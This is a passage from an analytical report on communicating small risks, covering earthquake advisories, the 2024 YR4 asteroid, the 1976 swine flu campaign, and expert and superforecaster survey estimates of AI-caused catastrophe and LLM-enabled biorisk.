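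|---|---|---|---|---|
| L'Aquila, Italy, March 2009 | None published | None published | There was no danger | An earthquake killed 309 people six days later |
| Hokkaido and Sanriku coast, Japan, December 2025 | 0.1% a week | 1% for one week | A large earthquake was more likely than normal, but uncertain | No larger earthquake that week |
| Same coast, April 2026 | 0.1% a week | 1% for one week | As in December | No larger earthquake that week |
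| Asteroid 2024 YR4 | Below 1% until late January 2025 | 3.1% at its peak | Level 3 on a scale of 0 to 10 | It will miss both Earth and the Moon |
| Swine flu, United States, 1976 | None given | None given to the president | An epidemic was "a very real possibility" | No epidemic |

### How a tremor multiplies the odds

An earthquake changes the stress on nearby faults and can set off further earthquakes. Most are smaller than the first, but occasionally one is larger. Seismologists can't tell which tremors will lead to a larger earthquake, but they can count how often this has happened after tremors of a similar size. According to AFP's *Japan lifts megaquake advisory week after powerful tremor* (2025), scientists put the chance of a megaquake, one of magnitude 8 or more, at 1% after an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more.

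This low figure fits the well-known pattern that earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up the magnitude scale. If a magnitude 7 earthquake has a 10% chance of setting off another at least as large within a week, it has about a 1% chance of setting off one of magnitude 8 or more.

A rise to a 1% weekly chance of a big earthquake looks larger in regions where such earthquakes are rarer. In a region that averages one every 20 years, the chance in an ordinary week is about 0.1%, so a rise to 1% is tenfold. In a region that averages one every 200 years, the ordinary chance is about 0.01%, so a rise to 1% is hundredfold. The danger in the coming week is the same in both regions, and 99 out of 100 such weeks will pass without a disaster.

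The increase is also brief. Strong shaking often comes within two or three days of the first shock, as Japan's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion (2025) told residents in December. One week at 1% carries about as much risk as ten ordinary weeks at 0.1%, so it raises the chance for the year only from 5.1% to 5.9%. By the cost-loss rule, that yearly rise is rarely enough to change a decision about a sea wall, but the higher risk during the week can easily justify a cheap precaution that lasts a week.

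### Reassurance in L'Aquila

Small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months when one of magnitude 4.1 struck on 30 March 2009. A local technician had alarmed residents by predicting a large earthquake from measurements of radon gas. On 31 March, members of Italy's national commission on major risks met in the city. According to the minutes, one seismologist said that a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but nobody could rule it out.

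Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, gave residents a different message. He told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were steadily releasing energy, and he agreed with the reporter's suggestion that people should relax with a glass of wine. Early on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

The theory about energy was wrong. Each one-point increase in magnitude multiplies the energy released by about 32, so it would take roughly 2,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4.1 to release as much as one of magnitude 6.3. A series of tremors makes a large earthquake somewhat more likely in the short term, so De Bernardinis was also wrong about whether the risk had risen or fallen.

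In 2012 a judge convicted him and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court cleared the six experts in 2014 and cut his sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015. The prosecution's case was mainly that the reassurance had persuaded some of the victims to stay indoors, when they would otherwise have followed a local habit of sleeping outside after a tremor. Many news reports said instead that the scientists were on trial for failing to predict an earthquake.

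Officials could reasonably have said "There will probably be no large earthquake this week," even though one came. That statement would also have left residents free to decide whether to spend a cold night outdoors. Evacuating the whole city would have been much harder to justify at odds of 1% or less, and officials who think only about evacuation may see no reason to mention such a small risk.

### Japan's advisories of 2025 and 2026

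Japan created its advisory for this coast because a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck there two days before the great earthquake and tsunami of 2011, according to a local newspaper report (菅野, 2026, *認知度は58％まで向上 北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報 市がアンケート結果公表*). Since December 2022, the government has issued the advisory when an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more strikes along the trenches off northern Japan.

The first such earthquake, of magnitude 7.5, struck off Aomori late in the evening of 8 December 2025. According to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore East of Aomori Prefecture on December 8*, the Japan Meteorological Agency examined the earthquake's location and other details and issued the advisory at 2 a.m., less than three hours later. In a statement in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), the government said that a large earthquake was more likely than normal,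 but that "it remains uncertain" whether one would come. It asked people in the 182 municipalities covered by the advisory to be ready to evacuate at any time, according to Jiji Press' *Many in Japan Urged to Stay Ready to Evacuate after Aomori Quake* (2025). It did not ask them to leave. No megaquake had happened when the agency lifted the advisory a week later.

A magnitude 7.7 earthquake on 20 April 2026 led to a second advisory for the same coast. Yugo Masutani, a Cabinet Office official, put the chance of a magnitude 8 or larger earthquake in the next week at about 1%, according to News On Japan's *Japan Gov't Warns of Possible Megaquake*. Nippon.com's *Earthquake Advisory* added that the usual chance is 0.1% and explained that the warning did not mean an earthquake was certain. Readers who saw both figures had a nearly complete message, but people who heard only that the chance was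 "higher than usual" could have imagined almost any number.

Rikuzentakata, a city on the Sanriku coast, surveyed residents after each advisory. It sent the second survey to 1,000 adults in June 2026, and 47% replied. 菅野 reports that 58% had known the advisory's name before the April announcement, about 19 percentage points more than in the first survey, and 92% said they understood at least roughly what it meant. During the week, 34% said they had checked their emergency supplies, 30% had checked evacuation sites or routes, 25% had stayed ready to flee at once, and 31% had done nothing in particular. The city also opened a voluntary shelter on the first night, and six people used it.

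These results suggest that the advisory prompted many people to take simple precautions without causing panic. The evidence is limited, since residents who ignored the advisory may also have ignored the survey, and people in a city devastated by the 2011 tsunami may take such warnings unusually seriously. Respondents also reported their own behaviour about two months later.

Ninety per cent of respondents wanted the advisories to continue, although both had been followed by an uneventful week. At a 1% chance, two quiet weeks are almost no evidence of whether the system works. Yoshio Nakamura, the head of the city's disaster bureau, still worries about which habit people are forming. He said they could get used to checking their preparations each time, or to assuming that they can safely do nothing.

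Local governments were less prepared than expected under the national rules. A Cabinet Office survey found that 69 of the 182 municipalities had no plan for responding to an advisory, according to Asia Today's *日 ‘후발 지진 주의정보’ 지자체 38%, 대응계획도 없었다*, which cites the newspaper Yomiuri. Among those with a plan, 89% said their response in December had gone fairly smoothly, compared with 79% of those without one. The difference is small, the municipalities rated themselves, and towns with more staff may be both more likely to write plans and better at responding. Imabetsu, one of the towns without a plan, had a single employee for this work.

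In summer 2024, the government issued an earlier advisory about a possible megaquake in the Nankai Trough, off Japan's southern Pacific coast. People responded with panic buying, cancelled events and closed businesses. The Independent blames the ambiguity of that warning. This is plausible, but the public also had less experience of such warnings in 2024, so better wording may not be the only reason for the calmer response in the north.

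### Why the asteroid's odds rose before they fell

Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, on 27 December 2024 and soon calculated that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. An impact could have devastated a city, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*.

Every measurement of an asteroid's position contains a small error, so early observations fit many slightly different paths. By the date of a possible impact, these paths have spread into a long, thin strip of space. The chance of an impact is roughly the share of the strip that Earth covers.

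Suppose the strip is 1.3 million kilometres long and includes Earth, which is about 13,000 kilometres wide. If every point on the strip is equally likely, the chance of an impact is 1%. New observations then shorten the strip to 420,000 kilometres. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%, although the asteroid's path has not changed. Further observations will probably leave Earth outside the strip, and the chance will then fall to zero. *2024 YR4* (2026) describes how the odds rose in this way in January 2025, as the asteroid's possible paths converged closer to Earth.

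This rise is compatible with the rule that a good forecast has no predictable trend. When the strip shrinks to about a third of its length, Earth stays on it about a third of the time. A 1% forecast therefore has about a one-in-three chance of rising to 3.1% and a two-in-three chance of falling to zero, which averages to about 1%. The public mostly hears about the asteroids whose odds have risen.

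A rise in impact probability after discovery is rare among all new asteroids, but much more common among those that still threaten Earth after a few weeks of observation. This may also explain why two accounts of 2024 YR4 seem to contradict each other. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) treats such a rise as common in cases like this one, whereas Live Science's *'Potentially hazardous' asteroid 2024 YR4 was Earth's first real-life planetary defense test* claims that 99.9% of newly discovered asteroids behave differently.

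### What the agencies did about 2024 YR4

Astronomers describe these threats with the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the asteroid's estimated size. 2024 YR4 reached level 1 within days of its discovery, as a few asteroids do each year. It reached level 3 on 27 January 2025, when the chance of an impact passed 1%. Only Apophis has been rated higher, at level 4 for part of a week in 2004. Its odds also peaked at almost 3%, but it rated higher because it is larger, at about 375 metres across. As with the IPCC's coloured risk charts, a reader can't work out the probability from the rating alone.

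The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which coordinates observatories around the world, had agreed in advance to notify governments when the chance of an impact passed 1%. It issued its first official notification on 29 January, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026). The Space Review reports that the notification also went to the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which national space agencies discuss how to respond to asteroid threats.

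The main response was to collect more data. As the asteroid moved away and grew fainter, only larger telescopes could see it, and IAWN helped observers avoid duplicating each other's work. A full moon then prevented new observations for about a week in February, which was part of the reason the odds stayed high. The odds peaked at about 3.1%, or 3.2% in some accounts, before observations in the second half of February ruled out an impact in 2032.

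NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) publicly updated the impact odds throughout. People prone to the trend effect may have expected a rise from 1% to 3% to continue, but astronomers knew that a sudden fall was more likely. IAWN's *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (2025), a set of slides from early February, lists simulating future impact probabilities among the lessons already learned. An agency could publish such simulations alongside the current figure. It could say, for example, that the chance will probably drop to zero by spring but might rise to 10% first.

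The asteroid still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon when it became too faint to see. Astronomers observed it again with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 and ruled out a lunar impact. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) shows that the new observations reduced the uncertainty in the asteroid's path by a factor of 32, to about 800 kilometres, so it had been roughly 26,000 kilometres before. To hit the Moon, the asteroid had to pass through a strip about 2,600 kilometres wide. A bell curve as wide as the earlier uncertainty, centred near the Moon, puts about 4% of the possible paths inside that strip. The new path passes more than 20,000 kilometres from the Moon, or about 25 times the remaining uncertainty. It also rules out any impact with Earth for the next 100 years.

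Reviews of the episode have been fairly positive. The Space Review reports that Nicky Fox, NASA's head of science, told Congress the first notification had helped to fix some minor problems in the process. *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025) suggested that agencies check routinely for impacts with the Moon and find faster ways to share information. The alarm also took up a lot of specialists' time. One said that 2024 YR4 "easily overwhelmed everything else that we were doing", according to Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses*. These views come mostly from people who took part, and they don't measure what the public or policymakers understood.

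### Swine flu without a number

In early 1976 a strain of swine flu infected recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. The strain resembled the virus that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic. One soldier died, 13 fell ill, and up to 500 may have caught the virus. On 10 March the outside experts who advised the Center for Disease Control (CDC) on vaccines met to decide what to recommend.

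Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, according to *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg's report on the episode for a later health secretary. They did not discuss these numbers at the meeting. The CDC's director, David Sencer, then described widespread swine flu in the coming winter as "a strong possibility" in a memo that went to the White House.

President Gerald Ford heard that a pandemic was "possible" and its probability "unknown", according to *Ford Announces*, a chapter of the same report. Theodore Cooper, the senior health official in the discussions, refused to give a number, although he once offered "one to 99". On 24 March Ford announced that there was "a very real possibility" of an epidemic and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

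The president might still have decided to buy vaccine if he had been given a numerical probability. Spending $135 million makes sense if vaccination would prevent at least $6.75 billion of harm in a pandemic that has a 2% chance of happening, or $675 million if the chance is 20%. A pandemic like that of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans, could have justified the cost even at 2%. But the president decided without knowing that his advisers' estimates differed by a factor of ten.

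Officials could also have revised a numerical estimate as evidence came in. By early April, nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere else. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (Dowdle, 2006) reports that in April and May a group of 15 experts put the chance of further outbreaks at 10%. If a coming pandemic had a 60% chance of being detected somewhere by July, finding nothing by then would lower a 10% estimate to about 4%. But Ford kept hearing that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, which was as true in July as in March.

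*Reflections*, the report's closing chapter, describes Sencer and Cooper as proud of refusing to give numbers. Many doctors thought it unprofessional to put a figure on a judgment that no experiment could support. The 15 experts gave figures only as a favour to a colleague who was writing a paper, and they resented it.

One adviser, Russell Alexander, offered a way to avoid this problem. He asked what evidence would make officials stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. Manufacturers had to start quickly, while they could still get enough fertilised eggs, but officials could have decided about the injections later. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have made mass vaccination depend on a second outbreak of a certain size. Officials could have agreed on such a trigger without agreeing on a probability.

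CDC staff objected to waiting because a vaccine takes about two weeks to work, and air travellers could have carried the virus across the country in that time. Some sceptics in state governments later claimed they could have planned and carried out a campaign within two months of a new outbreak, but that might still have been too slow.

Vaccination began in October and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*). Doctors then found more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis, among vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. Sencer and Millar estimate about one death from this side effect for every two million people vaccinated, which implies roughly 20 deaths. The pandemic never came, and the new health secretary dismissed Sencer.

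Sencer and Millar, who had both worked on the programme, still defended the decision 30 years later, arguing that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. They conceded that starting vaccination on the basis of one outbreak deserved serious debate, and that the president's prominent role had been a mistake because it made the programme look political. They also acknowledged that a presidential initiative is harder to stop.

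Neustadt and Fineberg knew that the alarm had been false, and so did the advisers who told them their private odds. The advisers may therefore have remembered being more doubtful than they were. However, the 15 experts gave their 10% estimate before anyone knew the outcome, and it lies in the middle of the range that the advisers remembered.

### Action levels, false alarms and trust

These cases suggest explanations that researchers could test, but they can't establish what causes a warning to succeed or fail. There are only a few of them, all well known, and they differ in hazard, country, decade and time available, so nobody can isolate the effect of a fixed action level or a published number.

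IAWN and the Japanese government had decided in advance what would trigger a warning. IAWN used a probability, while the Japanese government used the magnitude of the first earthquake, which is easier to measure and harder to dispute. In L'Aquila, officials had to decide under pressure whether to calm people or alarm them, and in 1976 Sencer had to persuade his superiors to act at all. Both situations gave officials a reason to overstate their case, and agreeing on a threshold beforehand may weaken that incentive. Any threshold is partly arbitrary, though, because a 1.1% chance is hardly more dangerous than a 0.9% chance.

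The size of the first response also seems to matter. At odds of 1%, a notification led astronomers to point more telescopes at an asteroid, and an advisory led families to check their supplies. Neither response cost much, and people could stop as soon as the danger passed. The swine flu programme went straight to vaccinating the whole population, which nobody could undo. An agency could set several probability thresholds in advance, with observation at the lowest and more expensive or irreversible measures only at higher ones.

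The evidence on trust is patchy. Rikuzentakata's residents still supported the advisories after two quiet weeks, but no comparable survey covers the asteroid. After 1976, a television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had "lost its innocence", and Neustadt and Fineberg feared that people would accuse the agency of crying wolf the next time. They thought the effect on the general public was probably small, but admitted that nobody had good information about it. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* later described a loss of public confidence, which both the start of the campaign and its sudden end may have caused.

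No disaster followed any of the official low-odds warnings in these cases, and the only disaster came after a reassurance. The cases therefore can't show whether people would credit an agency for having said "1%" before a disaster or blame it for not having said more. Japan's advisory could eventually provide better evidence, because the government will issue it again under the same rule. If other cities repeated Rikuzentakata's survey for each advisory, researchers could see whether people still check their supplies after five or ten advisories with no disaster.

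## Forecasts of AI catastrophe from surveys and tournaments

Seismologists could put the chance of a larger earthquake at 1% because they had counted what followed earlier tremors. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so the published probabilities come from people's judgments. These range from about one in a million to more than one in ten. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but some depends on whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question.

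### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or on other threats such as nuclear weapons and disease. They worked alone at first and then in teams, and could win prizes for well-argued reasons. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

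| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The size of the disagreement depends on the forecast year. The experts' probability of extinction is about 8 times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030.

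*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds during months of debate, although the Forecasting Research Institute paid them for persuading others. Readers commenting on the announcement pointed out that the experts were an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been more worried about AI than AI researchers in general, so their 3% estimate may not represent the field.

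*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later attempt by the institute, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. The two groups spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and seemed to understand each other's arguments. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow the gap, but expected the best one to close it by only about one percentage point. Over the next 1,000 years, though, the concerned group gave a broader set of bad outcomes a 40% chance, and the sceptics gave it 30%. Much of their dispute was therefore about when AI would become dangerous.

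### The 2026 panel and its two scenarios

The institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results. As in the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. This time the forecasters gave separate probabilities for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

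| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Risk ratio | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The institute summarises the difference as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but understates the ratio for 2030.

These conditional forecasts show how the small probability of a catastrophe depends on the pace of AI progress. Suppose an expert accepts the 2050 column, thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects slow progress otherwise. Her overall probability of a catastrophe by 2050 is 0.2 × 5% plus 0.8 × 1%, or 1.8%. If she sees a series of powerful new models and raises her probability of rapid progress to 50%, her overall probability rises to 3%, even though she has learned nothing new about how dangerous rapid progress would be. If an adviser publishes the conditional probabilities and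 the chance of each scenario, readers can see which of them changed.

A conditional forecast doesn't show that the driver causes the whole difference. A world with rapid progress might also have more rivalry between governments. But the panel's written reasons suggest that most forecasters had a causal link in mind, because optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

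Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the chance of one caused by AI at 10%. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

The tournament's AI experts forecast 12% in 2022. The 2026 panel's median forecast without a condition can't be above 10% if every expert on the panel thinks rapid progress is the most dangerous case. The panel seems less pessimistic, but the institute asked a different group of people, so the change doesn't show that the risk is falling.

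### The epidemic forecasts

The clearest case of a small probability that grows with AI capability comes from Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then asked how this would change if large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, reached certain capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the experts' median answers:

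| Assumption | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop users from tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA screen customers and orders. The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25% above it. The 1.5% assumes different capabilities, so the study did not find that safeguards would cut the risk from 1.5% to 0.4%.

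These forecasts lack only a stated level of confidence to be a complete message, and somebody can measure their driver with a test.

The risk ratio of 5 between the first two rows also understates the effect the experts had in mind, because the 0.3% baseline already allows for some chance that AI will reach the capability. If a forecaster gives the condition a 10% chance, her baseline is 0.1 × 1.5% plus 0.9 × r, where r is the risk if AI falls short. For a baseline of 0.3%, r must be about 0.17%, so she considers an epidemic nine times as likely if AI matches the virologists as if it doesn't.

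### What happened after AI met the condition

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 model against virologists and found that it had already matched them by April 2025. The institute thinks AI has probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

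A literal reading would therefore raise the forecast for 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5%, but there are good reasons to hesitate. When the experts imagined AI matching virologists by early 2026, they may have assumed it would also have improved at everything else, including hands-on laboratory help. If AI passes the test without those other improvements, the condition is met, but the world is less dangerous than the one they imagined. They may also have overestimated how hard the test was.

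A later survey fits this explanation but can't prove it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They answered after o3 had matched the virologists, but their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. Their definition of a large outbreak was also broader than the earlier one, because it included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage as well as those that killed 100,000. The two surveys had different respondents, so they can't show whether any individual failed to revise an estimate.

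The second group also predicted the result of a laboratory trial. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use LLMs from mid-2025.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
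| Median prediction of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant, so the trial found no sign that LLMs helped. When 65 of the forecasters answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

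Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to suppose that the trial was repeated in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of the LLM group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. A tenfold increase in success raised the estimated risk only about fourfold, presumably because a novice who can do three laboratory tasks is still far from being able to cause an epidemic. The forecasters predicted success rates of only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

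The second set of conditions is probably better than the troubleshooting test because it concerns what people can do with AI in a laboratory, not how well AI answers questions. But it is much slower and more expensive to check, and by the time a trial ends, developers may have released models that the novices never used.

### Asking for "1 in X"

In a survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, the institute asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction. The median answer was 5% among those who answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, among those who answered in odds.

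The two groups had also seen different example probabilities, so the format may not explain the whole gap. The group that used odds had seen many very rare events, which could have lowered their answers. A reader of the institute's announcement proposed testing the two explanations separately by showing one group rare events as percentages and the other group common events as "1 in X".

Medical research points in the opposite direction, since patients tend to think a risk is higher when they read it as "1 in X". But those patients are reading a number, while survey respondents have to produce one. Respondents asked for a percentage will probably think of whole numbers between 1 and 99, and may write 1% to mean "almost impossible", whereas those asked to fill in the X can keep adding zeros. If the same people would answer 5% or 1 in 15 million depending on the format of the question, neither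 answer is much use as an estimate.

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another reader replied that even a much smaller effect would matter. If asking for odds lowered the AI experts' answers only a hundredfold, their 3% chance of extinction would become 0.03%. The institute has since listed better ways of asking for low probabilities among its research plans, in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

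Until someone runs that test on experts, the ratio between two answers is probably safer to use than either answer alone. If a biologist writes 0.3% and then 1.5% on the same form, and the format distorts both numbers by a similar factor, the increase would still be about fivefold, though the absolute probabilities would be unreliable.

### Mean or median

The 77 forecasters in the later outbreak survey had a median of 0.3%, but the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. When answers vary this much, the choice between mean and median matters a lot. If one forecaster changed her answer from almost zero to 20%, the mean would rise by 0.26 percentage points, while the median would barely move.

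*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a 2022 competition, shows how widely estimates can differ. It surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, who gave an average probability of 23% that out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe if somebody invented human-level AI. They also estimated the probability of six separate steps towards a catastrophe, and multiplying the average answers gave 19%. The essay's own best estimate, from a method that allows for uncertainty about each step, is 1.6%.

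To see why in a simpler case, suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other's. The average for each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the four equally likely combinations give 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median is 9%, and three times out of four the true risk is below 10%. A longer chain is more likely to include at least one step with a low probability, which pulls the product down.

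The essay concludes that people probably live in a low-risk world, which follows if the steps are independent and all necessary. But 25% is still the right number for an official who must decide before knowing which of the four combinations is true, because the 81% case contributes most of the expected harm. The institute has good reason to report medians, which better describe what a typical forecaster thinks and protect a survey from careless or extreme answers. But a reader who multiplies a median by the size of a loss may get an expected loss that is too low.

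### What counts as a catastrophe, and by when

Researchers use "catastrophe" for outcomes of very different sizes. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a catastrophe by 2030 a chance of 1% even if progress is rapid. Most of the difference probably comes from the definitions:

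| Experts | Outcome | Window | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 panel | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% |
| MIT | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights | Five years | At least 10% for each of 18 risks |
| 2026 panel, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2050 | 5% |
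| 2022 tournament | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2050 | 5% |
| 2022 tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people are left | By 2050 | 1.1% |

The second definition comes from a press text, *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken*. Losses of $100 billion are enough to meet it, and a single large cyberattack might cause them without killing anybody. The same text reports that realistic safeguards would reduce the number of risks above 10% from 18 to five.

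MIT's experts also judged each risk separately. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%, higher than the 62% the panel gave to a smaller event over a much longer period. The risks surely overlap, since one event could count under several headings, but they would have to overlap heavily for this to explain the whole difference. The experts may also have rated each risk too high when they considered it by itself, as officials did with the paired questions in Friedman's survey.

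Superforecasters' answers changed even more with the definition. In 2022 they were far less worried than experts about extinction, but on the 2026 panel they gave the smaller harm event a 70% chance by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. These views are compatible, since AI could be likely to kill 50 people and still almost certain not to kill everyone. Superforecasters' scepticism about AI risk therefore applies only to the worst outcomes.

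Small changes in wording can also make a conditional forecast look more informative than it is. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters then put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 1%. The same people's earlier forecasts, which covered only extinction caused by AI, had put the chance at 0.225%. Hadshar describes this as more than a fourfold increase, but superforecasters in the full tournament had already put the chance of extinction from all causes at 1%. Some participants may have assumed that the later question was about AI, but part of the increase could come from the change in wording.

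Extending the window to 2200 raised the superforecasters' answer from 1% to 3%.

### Why nobody can score a 1% forecast

Suppose one forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.1%. A year without a catastrophe favours the lower forecast, but only by a factor of 1.009 (99.9% divided by 99%). It would take about 330 such years to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1. A single catastrophe would favour the higher forecast by 10 to 1, but if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

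Asking forecasters about many different rare events would help test their accuracy if the events were independent and researchers could agree on what to count. Within a few years, forecasters could build a track record on rare industrial accidents or bank failures, but a good record on bank failures might not carry over to AI.

Ordinary scoring rules also reward people for ignoring rare disasters. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) argues that current measures barely penalise forecasters who neglect such risks and give little credit to those who foresee them. A forecaster who answers 0% to every question about a disaster will score very well until one happens. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

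There is a further objection to yes-or-no questions. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply in a dispute with defenders of forecasting tournaments, argues that the chance of passing a threshold doesn't reveal the expected harm. For a non-negative loss X and a threshold K, the expected harm from events above the threshold is

K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

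A forecaster's answer gives only P(X > K), the probability that the loss X exceeds a threshold K. The expected loss from events above K also depends on how quickly the probability falls for larger losses. For example, if the chance that an epidemic kills more than x people falls as 1/x³, epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people have an average toll of 150,000. If it falls as 1/x^1.2, the average is 600,000. Two experts who both put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.3% could therefore differ fourfold on the expected deaths. Asking about several thresholds, such as the tournament's questions about the death of 10% of people and about extinction, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

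Because nobody could check forecasts for 2100, the tournament used reciprocal scoring for its longer-range questions. Participants predicted what the other forecasters would say, and the institute rewarded those who came closest. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. The top fifth contained only five people, so this is weak evidence that better judges are less worried. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with each other. Reciprocal scoring measures how well people know a group's opinion, which could be wrong.

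### The record on faster questions

Some of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses 38 of them, including four on AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
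| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

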